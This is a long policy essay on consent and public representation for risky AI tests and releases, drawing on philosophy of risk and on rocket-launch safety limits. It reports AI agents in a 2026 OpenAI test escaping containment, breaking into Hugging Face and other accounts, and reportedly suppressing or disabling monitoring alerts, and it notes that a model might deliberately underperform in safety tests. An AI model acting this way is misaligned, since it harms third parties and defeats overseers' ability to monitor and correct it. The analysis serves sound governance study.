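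The experts also spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity for each risk, looking five years ahead. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are the average probabilities they gave it for some of the risks they rated highest:

| Risk | If current practices continue | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
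| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

If current practices continued, 18 of the 24 risks would have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 would still have at least a 5% chance.

The 21% chance of catastrophe covers large enough financial losses as well as a million deaths. The risks overlap, so their percentages should not be added together. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far stricter definition of catastrophe that starts at about 800 million deaths. The ranking of who is vulnerable is more reliable than the probabilities, because the experts agreed most about who was extremely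 vulnerable and disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes.

The study also leaves gaps for designing a concurrence rule. All affected stakeholders are in one category, so a person in a country that cannot regulate the developer gets the same rating as a person in California. The five-year horizon largely leaves out later generations. Of the participants, 79% were from Europe or North America, so the panel under-represents much of the world that it describes as vulnerable.

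### The people exposed in July 2026

Eight months after the panel finished, an incident showed how early third parties can be exposed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

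According to OpenAI, the internal test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters it uses in its products.

Hugging Face and its staff were the most directly affected. The intruders also accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reports, citing the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users in general to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI found a few more accounts that models had entered during other evaluations. The exposed group was larger than this, because the agents might have chosen a different target.

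There is no sign that OpenAI had asked any of these people for their consent. Hugging Face clearly had not agreed, since it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know whose model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, but he said this after the intrusion and could not speak for the owners of the other accounts.

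OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In military terms, the behaviour was close to a known hazard that no official had formally accepted.

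### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

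Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI objects to California's suit. A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that it singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not yet decided the case.

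An attorney general resembles a user representative in some ways, as a public official who speaks for exposed people and is outside the developer's chain of command. But Bonta had no power to prevent the test and could act only after people had been exposed. The civil penalties may also be a weak deterrent. They are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state is also seeking court orders and the surrender of profits, which could matter more.

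### When agreement would have to come

Under the military standard, the July test would have been a non-fielding event, so whoever was responsible for the exposed people and equipment would have had to concur with any Serious or High risk before the test started. A model with its refusals reduced and its filters off is much like a prototype without its final safety features, which needs its own risk acceptance. Agreement to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards would not have covered the test.

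The rule is hard to apply because it is unclear who the representative would be. Read literally, it required asking Hugging Face, which was responsible for the exposed servers, but nobody knew beforehand that the agents would go there. Engineers at a missile range can calculate how far debris will fly and map the danger area, but when the containment of an AI test fails, the danger area is more or less every computer connected to the internet. The representative would have to speak for a broad class of people without knowing which of them will be affected.

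The July incident also rules out some of the more convenient moments for asking:

| When concurrence is due | Would it have come before the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Public release | Not for the prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release |
| First use in the company's ordinary work | Not necessarily, since this was a test |
| Each test with safeguards reduced | Yes |
| First training or test run in which the model can act through software | Yes, and before the dangerous behaviour emerged |

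Concurrence for AI would therefore have to come before the first training or test run in which a model can act through software and could seriously harm outsiders if containment failed. Waiting until release or even internal use is too late. Boone describes a passage in California's complaint about agents working inside OpenAI that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Before testing a new model, an AI developer can estimate how dangerous it is by starting from the test results of its previous model and assuming that the new one will be more capable. Aircraft programs similarly rely on estimates from earlier designs before a first flight. The developer's estimate will be rough, since nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it, but the developer already relies on an estimate of this kind when it decides how strong the containment needs to be.

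Developers run tests too often for any representative to review each one. A single concurrence could cover a series of runs under stated conditions, much as the Air Force now makes one risk acceptance before first flight. The developer would have to seek concurrence again if the model became markedly more capable, or if the developer wanted to weaken the containment or remove safeguards. Covering many runs at once gives the representative fewer chances to refuse, so the conditions would need to be specific.

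Release would still need a separate concurrence, because it exposes people to misuse by strangers, which a contained test does not. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, a refusal can work only before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

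## Deciding what counts as consent when people cannot be asked one by one

A public representative who concurs with an AI release agrees to a risk that other people will bear. Asking those people directly would be more respectful, but nobody can refuse their share of the risk from a powerful AI model without stopping the release for everybody. Informed consent works in medicine, where a doctor explains an operation and the patient may refuse it, because one patient's refusal doesn't stop anyone else's operation.

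### A veto for everyone

Requiring every exposed person to agree gives each of them a veto. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result a "society of stalemates". Pedestrians could forbid driving through their town, and drivers could forbid the pedestrians to heat their homes with coal, because each activity slightly raises someone else's chance of dying.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) quotes Hansson's view that any procedure weaker than a veto for each person "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so should not be called informed consent. A project that affects millions of people therefore either needs unanimity or goes ahead without the informed consent of some of them.

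In a large population, unanimity is practically impossible even when almost everyone is willing. Suppose a million people decide independently, and each has a 99.99% chance of agreeing. About 100 will probably refuse. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9999^1,000,000, or roughly 4 in 10^44. With 10,000 people, it would be about 37%.

A natural fix is to let people veto only risks above a certain size. Hansson discusses an objection to this from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A tradition that treats stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no minimum harm, so it can hardly adopt a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of death is different from a small theft, but finds no basis in a theory of rights for choosing a particular threshold, so the choice has to rest on something else.

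Hansson has also complained that informed consent limits the public to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. That is usually fine for surgery, but people who have to live with a new technology may care more about alternatives its developers never proposed.

User concurrence avoids the arithmetic by giving the veto to one representative, whose authority then needs some justification other than each person's consent.

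### Silence and imagined agreement

MacLean (1982) argued in *Risk and Consent* that consent is still the most promising justification for centralised decisions that impose risks, although nobody can obtain actual consent from large numbers of people. MacLean therefore considered other kinds of consent and what a reasonable person would agree to.

Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct or silence. People who drive, fly or take dangerous jobs for higher pay show which risks they will accept for which benefits, so a regulator might infer that they would accept a new technology with similar risks and benefits. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, calls this implied consent and doubts that it counts for much. The inference requires a common scale for comparing quite different risks. It also assumes that people apply the same values in a market as elsewhere, and that those values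 don't change over time. When nobody knows the probabilities, there may be nothing to compare. In practice, the experts who make the comparison decide for everyone else.

Silence can be evidence of agreement when people have received a notice and can object, as in the Air Force's interim acceptances. Bystanders to an AI deployment usually receive no notice and have no way to object.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. For public decisions, the usual method is to describe fair conditions, imagine reasonable people choosing under them, and adopt what they would choose.

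An obvious objection to relying on imagined agreement is that people are not bound by an agreement they never made. If the imagined people would choose a policy for good reasons, one could cite those reasons without mentioning consent. A partial reply is that people want two things from consent: to be treated in line with their own deepest commitments, and to have the final say. Imagined agreement can provide the first but not the second. For example, a surgeon who withholds a blood transfusion from an unconscious patient because the patient has always refused them is respecting that patient, even without a signature.

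Hansson also argues that reasonable people follow different rules when they face risk, so there may be no single choice that all of them would make. This problem is especially serious for AI. Some people would accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for a cure for cancer, while others would refuse at almost any odds. A theorist can get unanimity by assuming that everybody follows the same rule, but then the rule alone determines the choice and the consent adds nothing.

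### The precedent from climate engineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. It is probably the closest precedent for AI in the literature on consent, because it could affect everyone and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposals for governing it, researchers should notify and consult the people affected wherever possible, and ideally get their prior informed consent.

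Wong argues that many writers on geoengineering assume only actual consent is enough, without noticing that this follows from a particular view of democracy. People who think a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it took part in making it will naturally require actual consent. Those who favour representative democracy may accept hypothetical consent to the institution that decides. Other writers whom Wong discusses would drop explicit consent and instead require a legitimate institution that represents everyone affected and respects their moral rights. A public version of user concurrence would need something close to this.

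Wong describes two ways to choose a model of consent. The first is to defend a theory of democracy and then derive the model from it, though people around the world are unlikely to agree on the theory. The second is to start from the particular project and consider what is practical and what the affected people believe makes a decision legitimate.

The second approach is more flexible, but it will tend to require the weakest form of consent from the largest projects, because asking people becomes harder as more of them are exposed. A developer should not get an easier test because its product could harm more people. If asking everyone is impractical, the substitute should be stricter in some other way, such as a lower limit on the risk.

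Some writers think other concerns can entirely override the need for consent. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that consent from states and their citizens to solar geoengineering is not an absolute requirement, because the climate is worsening and too little is being done about it. Advocates of fast AI development make a similar argument, citing disease instead of climate change.

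### Paying people instead of asking them

Another possibility is to let developers impose risks without permission as long as they pay for any harm. This would let them pursue useful projects without bargaining with everyone they might affect, and would give them a financial reason to be careful.

In 1974, Nozick considered whether compensating people after they are harmed could replace getting their consent beforehand, and he found two problems. First, people would fear some harms even if they knew they would be compensated, and nobody would compensate those who were afraid but escaped injury. Second, compensation only restores victims to where they were, so they lose the share of the gains they could have demanded if they had been able to refuse in advance. Nozick therefore thought that some dangerous acts could be prohibited, with compensation for people the ban disadvantages.

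Liability is the legal form of this idea. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power because a reactor accident, like an AI catastrophe, could cause more harm than the industry can pay for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can be paid quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage itself. Nuclear operators who fail to secure their plants are also liable for harm that third parties cause as a result. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems.

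European lawmakers considered an AI Liability Directive but abandoned it in early 2025. American courts can already find a company negligent for following common practice if that practice was unreasonable. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

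Liability works much less well for catastrophes. A company with $100 billion in assets that takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage creates $100 billion in expected damage. Since it can lose only its assets, its own expected loss is $1 billion, or 1% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help up to the insurer's limit. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring or hear a claim.

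Compensation can therefore supplement permission, but it cannot replace it for harms that leave the victims dead or the developer bankrupt.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a moral theory associated mainly with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a test that does not require anyone's actual consent. Under this test, an act is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People's complaints are compared one at a time and not added up, so saving one person from a fatal illness takes priority over sparing any number of people a mild headache.

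The theory becomes harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the problem through an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of these vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
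| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 already identified children die |

Frick judges complaints before the outcome is known, which philosophers call *ex ante*. Under vaccine 2, each child can then complain only of a 0.1% chance of death, which is a weaker complaint than the certain paralysis under vaccine 1. Rüger gives a healthy life a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child and vaccine 1 is worth 8, so anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose vaccine 2. Because this is true of every child, Frick thinks vaccine 2 is justifiable to all of them. Vaccine 3 is not, because 1,000 children could each object that it gives them no chance at all.

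The *ex post* view is based on the complaints people have after the outcome. About 1,000 children will die under vaccine 2, and each will have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. This view therefore favours vaccine 1. Its main drawback is that it seems to forbid too much, since bridge building and air travel are also almost certain to kill somebody eventually. Scanlon held a version of this view but changed his position, partly because of Frick's work.

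Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will save the hostages but leave them disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are slightly better when the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.62) than when he shoots at the others (about 9.52). Rüger sees no reason why hiding who is in the weak box should make it right to let Zeta die.

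Before an AI system is released, nobody knows which hospital an attacker will choose, so every patient's complaint looks small. A developer should not be able to strengthen its case by declining to find out who is most vulnerable. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* reasoning also has trouble explaining what the developer owes the victims afterwards. If the risk was fair to everyone beforehand, it is unclear on what grounds those who were harmed can claim compensation.

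The theory also handles extinction poorly. A vaccine that kills one person in a thousand and a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone give each individual the same complaint beforehand. Most people would consider the machine much worse, because if it goes wrong no one survives, but a contractualist who compares only personal complaints has no obvious way to agree.

### A system that works to each person's advantage

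Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Traffic is an easy case because, although drivers endanger one another, nearly everyone benefits from travel, deliveries and ambulances.

The proposal is attractive because it applies to each person separately, so a large profit for the founder of an AI company cannot make up for a loss to a farmer on another continent. But the result depends heavily on how one draws the boundaries of the system. A developer could define the system as technological progress since 1800, which has benefited almost everybody, and present its latest model as one more step in that progress.

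Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, proposes a stricter version that regulators could apply to one activity at a time. Regulators would permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if no one can be expected to be worse off because of it. If some people would otherwise be expected to lose, regulators could require stricter safety standards or redirect some of the benefits to those people.

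Suppose the farmer has 40 years left to live and can expect better medicine from AI to add six months. A risk of death above about 1.2% would leave the farmer with a shorter expected life. The developer could then lower the risk or make sure the farmer gets more of the medicine. A representative could use this test without asking eight billion people. People could dispute the estimates, but the representative would at least have to consider the person with the worst bargain instead of the average person.

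### Consent by vote

Democratic consent replaces the individual veto with a collective one. Citizens who lose a vote have not consented to the policy, but they had an equal say and can try to reverse it at the next election. Societies already decide on war and taxes this way, because those decisions also affect people who would have refused.

However, voters in one country cannot consent for people elsewhere. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Voters also choose candidates with positions on hundreds of issues, so an election rarely shows clearly whether they accept one technology. Losing a vote is tolerable because voters can reverse the decision later, but reversing it would not help after an irreversible catastrophe.

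One could reply that these faults are a reason to improve votes rather than abandon them, since the current alternative is to let companies decide. Basic rights could protect minorities from risks that a majority would willingly impose on them. Even so, a vote is better suited to authorizing a representative than to deciding whether a particular model should go ahead.

### Häggström's taxi

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, applies many of these ideas to AI. His argument starts with a taxi driver who asks you and your family for permission to jump the gap in a bridge that is opening. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

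In August 2025, Häggström compared the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks three differences between the cases gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe. The potential benefits were far larger than five minutes, but the potential loss was eight billion lives instead of four. The driver also asked for consent, which Altman did not.

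Häggström does not demand zero risk. A 1 in 10^30 chance of catastrophe would be lower than the chance of starting a world war by crossing the street. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. That is a lot for one product, but Häggström is reluctant to base a prohibition on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because decision theorists still dispute whether such calculations are valid.

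The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save us from other threats to humanity. Häggström gives no number, but says his is far below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10%. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at 10% to 25%.

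Someone who finds a 2% risk of human extinction acceptable for GPT-5 will presumably find it acceptable for GPT-6 and for each competing model. If every release carries a separate 2% risk, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten releases and about a 49% chance of surviving 35. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The releases may not be independent, though. One model's safety is some evidence that similar models will be safe, and a later model could help control the dangers of an earlier one. Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole. These points support Häggström's warning against applying the same figure separately to each release. A representative who concurs with one model at a time needs to keep a running total of the risks, including those from other companies' models.

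Häggström also argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small, and that current safety tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. A capable model might deliberately underperform in a test. Testers also have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress, but he still thinks that AI companies need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he saw nothing like this in 2025. He concludes that the companies' race to build more powerful AI is morally impermissible, and calls for strict regulation in the United States followed by binding international agreements.

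The argument depends heavily on the size of the risk. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion could accept Häggström's taxi argument and still favor releasing the model. We learn little about the risk from the fact that GPT-5 came out that month without causing extinction, since the taxi would also reach the other side 99 times in 100.

### The cost of waiting

The taxi's passengers lose five minutes by refusing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work drew much attention to the risk of extinction from AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people could lose their lives by refusing AI. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might be able to cure both.

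Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have an average of about 40 years left. If AI medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

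Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would continue to die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the remaining risk falls to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*). Here *m₀* is the yearly rate of death now, *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Some results from his formulas:

| Risk if launched today | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
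|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 3% |

Bostrom adds that many people would refuse a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death. This suggests that they value extra years less as they accumulate, which favours waiting longer. Safety research may also go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

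A simplification in Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The model uses a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year for everyone, so that people have an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 62 million a year, or one person in 130, so a short delay would mean about a third as many deaths as the model implies. With the real death rate and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, launching soon would be worthwhile only once the risk had fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%.

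That is still a high tolerance for extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. So the case for taking some risk still holds after the correction, at least if we care only about people alive now and expect AI to extend their lives dramatically.

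### Would the patient sign?

A heart patient who chooses surgery accepts the risk for himself, but a surgeon who operated on a whole ward without their consent because the average patient would benefit would be committing a crime. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains mainly that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He suggests that agreement from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for such a momentous step.

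Bostrom's figures are at best evidence of hypothetical consent, and they rest on the assumption that people mainly want longer and better lives for themselves. Häggström thinks that most people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He regards it as unacceptable paternalism to override them on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests. People may also want their children to grow up or the world they know to continue, and refusing the risk for those reasons is not a miscalculation.

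Bostrom claims less than readers might infer from the 97% figure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis does not by itself support any policy, and the forum version advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. A critic in the online discussion objected that people would quote the conclusions as a case for acceleration anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complex moral view, so its implications are worth knowing.

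Bostrom's argument exposes a weakness in the demand for consent. People dying of cancer have not consented to a delay. A contractualist would have to count their complaint too, which is as serious as that of someone a reckless launch would kill. Killing people is morally different from failing to save them, which gives refusal some priority. But refusal can still harm people by causing delay, and a public representative should have to consider them.

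The argument also affects who that representative should be. Bostrom points out that if the people who influence a launch are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait, and a temporary pause could become permanent. A panel of healthy professionals in their forties could make this mistake without noticing. However, better medicine from narrower AI systems could make waiting less harmful, and Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer delay.

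### Children and people not yet born

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. A parent can consent to a child's operation because the parent knows the child and the operation is for the child's benefit. That authority does not obviously extend to risking the child's life to benefit other people.

Children's interests in AI risk also differ from those of adults. In Bostrom's simplest model, if AI medicine would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 5 years left should accept a launch with up to an 80% chance of killing everyone, while a child with 70 years left should refuse anything above 22%. A vote among adults leaves out many of the people with the most to lose from a hasty launch. Bostrom thinks affection roughly offsets this difference in interests, since grandparents care about their grandchildren and the young care about their grandparents. A public decision should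 not depend on that affection, though he may be right about families.

People who do not yet exist cannot consent to anything, and asking what they would say if they could is of limited help. People born into a world that AI has damaged will have an ordinary complaint about what earlier generations did to them. If humanity dies out, however, the people who would have been born will never exist to complain, so a theory based on individual complaints cannot easily account for them.

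Counting each future person equally has the opposite problem, because they far outnumber everyone else. Using Bostrom's older estimate of 10^16 possible future people on Earth, Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Bostrom's 2026 paper sets these people aside. Häggström also considers it impractical to bring them into arguments about AI, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. For a concurrence rule, it would be simpler to instruct someone to speak for the interests of later generations than to attribute consent to those generations.

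### Risks of unknown size

Most of these theories assume that someone can state the probability. Hansson gives an example of how quickly such confidence can disappear. You check a revolver, find it empty and say you know it is unloaded. Someone then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger. It is rational to say no, because a doubt you could ignore before matters now that your life is at stake. Hansson adds that for a non-expert, much of the risk from a complex technology may be the chance that the experts are wrong. A developer who reports a 0.1% risk has not told the public how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

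The uncertainty in AI is often about facts that are already settled. Before a release, a model either has a dangerous tendency that the tests missed or does not. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints by the objective risk, rather than by a probability based on what the decision-maker knows. Under this rule, a developer could not weaken anyone's complaint by remaining ignorant. The rule is good for judging a decision afterwards, but it is hard to follow beforehand, when the developer does not know the objective risk.

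People can still agree to a risk of unknown size if someone tells them that the size is unknown. Volunteers for the first human trial of a drug do this, and they can usually leave if the early results are bad. But people who accept a risk after being told it is 0.1% have not agreed to it if it turns out to be 10%. An agreement on behalf of the public should therefore specify the evidence and safeguards it relies on, and should lapse if either proves worse than the developer reported. MIL-STD-882E already works this way for fielded systems. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so uncertainty about the risk has to count against the release from the start.

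## How rocket launches, emergency medicine and other fields handle an exposed public

Several fields expose people to risk without being able to ask each of them for consent, so they use substitutes. Rocket companies have to stay within numerical limits on risk to the public, doctors who test emergency treatments have to consult the community, and a Finnish town can refuse a nuclear waste repository. Some of these arrangements are decades old, so there is evidence of what happens when somebody objects.

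### A rocket's passengers and the people below

US law lets passengers on a commercial rocket accept almost any risk. Since 2004 Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, from issuing rules for the safety of people on board. According to the FAA, the ban currently runs until 2028.

Spaceflight passengers get information about the risks instead of protection from them. According to the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a draft guide for operators, the company must tell each passenger in writing about the hazards and the safety record of vehicles that have carried people, and that the government has not certified this vehicle as safe. The company cannot delegate this to a travel agent, and it can take only a refundable deposit until the passenger has signed a consent form. Passengers can also ask the company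 questions in person. Only people aged 18 or older can sign the form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), it must name the specific vehicle and state that the passenger understands the risk and is aboard voluntarily.

The FAA limits the risk to people under the flight path rather than asking them to sign anything. The limits cover individual risk (the chance that a given person is harmed) and collective risk (the expected number of people harmed in the whole exposed population). The table combines the current FAA limits, from eCFR's *Safety criteria*, with those in the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), an advisory standard that the US military's test ranges wrote together. Each limit applies to a single launch. A casualty is a death or serious injury.

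| Group | One person's chance of becoming a casualty | Expected casualties in the group | Who uses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | FAA and test ranges |
| Workers needed at neighbouring sites | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | FAA and test ranges |
| Mission-essential personnel | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003, counting neighbouring workers too | Test ranges |

Each limit rules out launches that the other would allow. A rocket that flies over one isolated farmhouse could meet the collective limit while giving the farmer a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, which is 100 times the individual limit. A flight over a city of 10 million could give each resident only a 1 in a billion chance of injury and still exceed the collective limit by a factor of 100.

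The FAA also has a test that doesn't depend on how likely the rocket is to fail. If a foreseeable failure would be expected to cause more than 0.001 casualties once it happened, the operator needs a way to abort the flight, often by destroying the rocket, or proof that the vehicle is reliable enough. This applies even to a flight that meets the collective limit. For example, a flight with one chance in a million of hitting a stadium and injuring 100 people just meets that limit, with 0.0001 expected casualties. Proof of reliability is practically impossible to get, because FAA guidance mentions 87,000 flights without a failure and the agency had licensed little more than 900 launches by early 2026.

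### Why the public gets a stricter limit

The Range Commanders Council describes the public's acceptance of risk as involuntary and that of mission-essential personnel as voluntary. It says the public should face no more risk than it does from other involuntary, government-regulated activities of vital interest to the country. It also says mission-essential personnel should face no more risk than people in comparable high-risk occupations.

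These limits partly fill a gap in MIL-STD-882E. A family living near a missile range has no user representative to refuse a risk on its behalf, but the limits cap that risk. However, a range commander may accept a higher risk if the mission and the national need warrant it, through a documented waiver that should "preferably" come before the mission. Local government has a say only through an agreement with the range, which takes precedence over the standard if the range has explained the standard to local representatives.

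The FAA (2019) gave different reasons for its own middle category, workers at neighbouring launch sites, for whom it proposed a risk limit ten times looser than the public's. It argued that sending them away would disrupt other launches or weaken security, and that the extra risk was minimal. It also thought they were more likely than the public to be trained for the hazards, but declined to require training because that would burden operators. Cleaners and office staff at the same sites keep the public's stricter limit, because the FAA did not think avoiding a break in routine work justified the risk. The neighbouring workers receive notice of the launch, but the argument for exposing them is based on convenience and hardly at all on their agreement.

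Launch operators must also be able to pay third-party claims up to a limit set by the FAA. The FAA sets the limit so that claims have only a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding it. Above that limit, the federal government can pay up to roughly $3 billion (the 2016 figure) if Congress appropriates the money.

### How the launch limits have held up

In September 2025 the FAA's *Elevating Safety for Rocket Launches and Reentries* reported that no member of the public had died or been injured in 41 years and more than 1,000 licensed operations. That record excludes people on board, such as the co-pilot who died when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014.

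The record is good, but it is weak evidence that launches stay within the limits. If 1,000 launches had each carried the maximum collective risk allowed, the expected total would be 0.1 casualties. If the true risk had been ten times higher, the expected total would be one casualty, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 37%, assuming casualties occur one at a time.

SpaceX's Starship, the most powerful rocket ever built, has further strained the arrangement. Three of its five launches in 2025 ended in explosions, and two of those dropped debris over busy air routes, according to ProPublica. After the January explosion, residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, found pieces of rocket on beaches and roads, and the accident damaged a car.

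Britain had no power to refuse the ninth Starship flight, but in May 2025 a British minister asked the United States to consider moving the launch or changing its path, or failing that, its timing. ProPublica reports that the FAA approved the launch the next day, on the condition that an investigation into the previous explosion be completed first. The agency enlarged the area closed to aircraft and said the launch would avoid peak travel times. The islands' main airport had to close during the launch window.

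Airline pilots wanted something closer to a right of refusal. In January 2025, their largest American union asked the FAA for better information about high-risk areas, so that crews could decide in time whether to reject a route beneath a rocket's path. The FAA promised to review its procedures. A year later, it warned in a safety alert that launches could "significantly reduce safety" for aircraft, ProPublica reported.

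Vogell and Philip (2026) found in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* that SpaceX had used tourists' videos to help track the debris, while the FAA refused to release records that would show where it fell. People living under the flight path therefore cannot check whether the official estimate of their risk was accurate.

The lack of a representative matters most when someone proposes to change the limits. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), written by industry and government members, urged the FAA to keep reviewing the limits and to consider raising them. It argued that the limits were more than 15 years old and held back an industry on which the country increasingly relies. It also objected that the FAA had started counting more of the risk to ships without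 raising the total allowed. That objection is reasonable, but a representative of the ships' crews might have proposed reducing the risk instead.

Because the FAA's limits apply to each launch, more launches mean more risk for the same people. Someone exposed to 100 launches a year, each at the individual limit, would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. The committee discussed an annual risk budget for the whole industry but could not agree on one. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the FAA has since introduced a policy that accepts more risk to aircraft and drops a rolling limit meant to contain it, just as launches are becoming more frequent.

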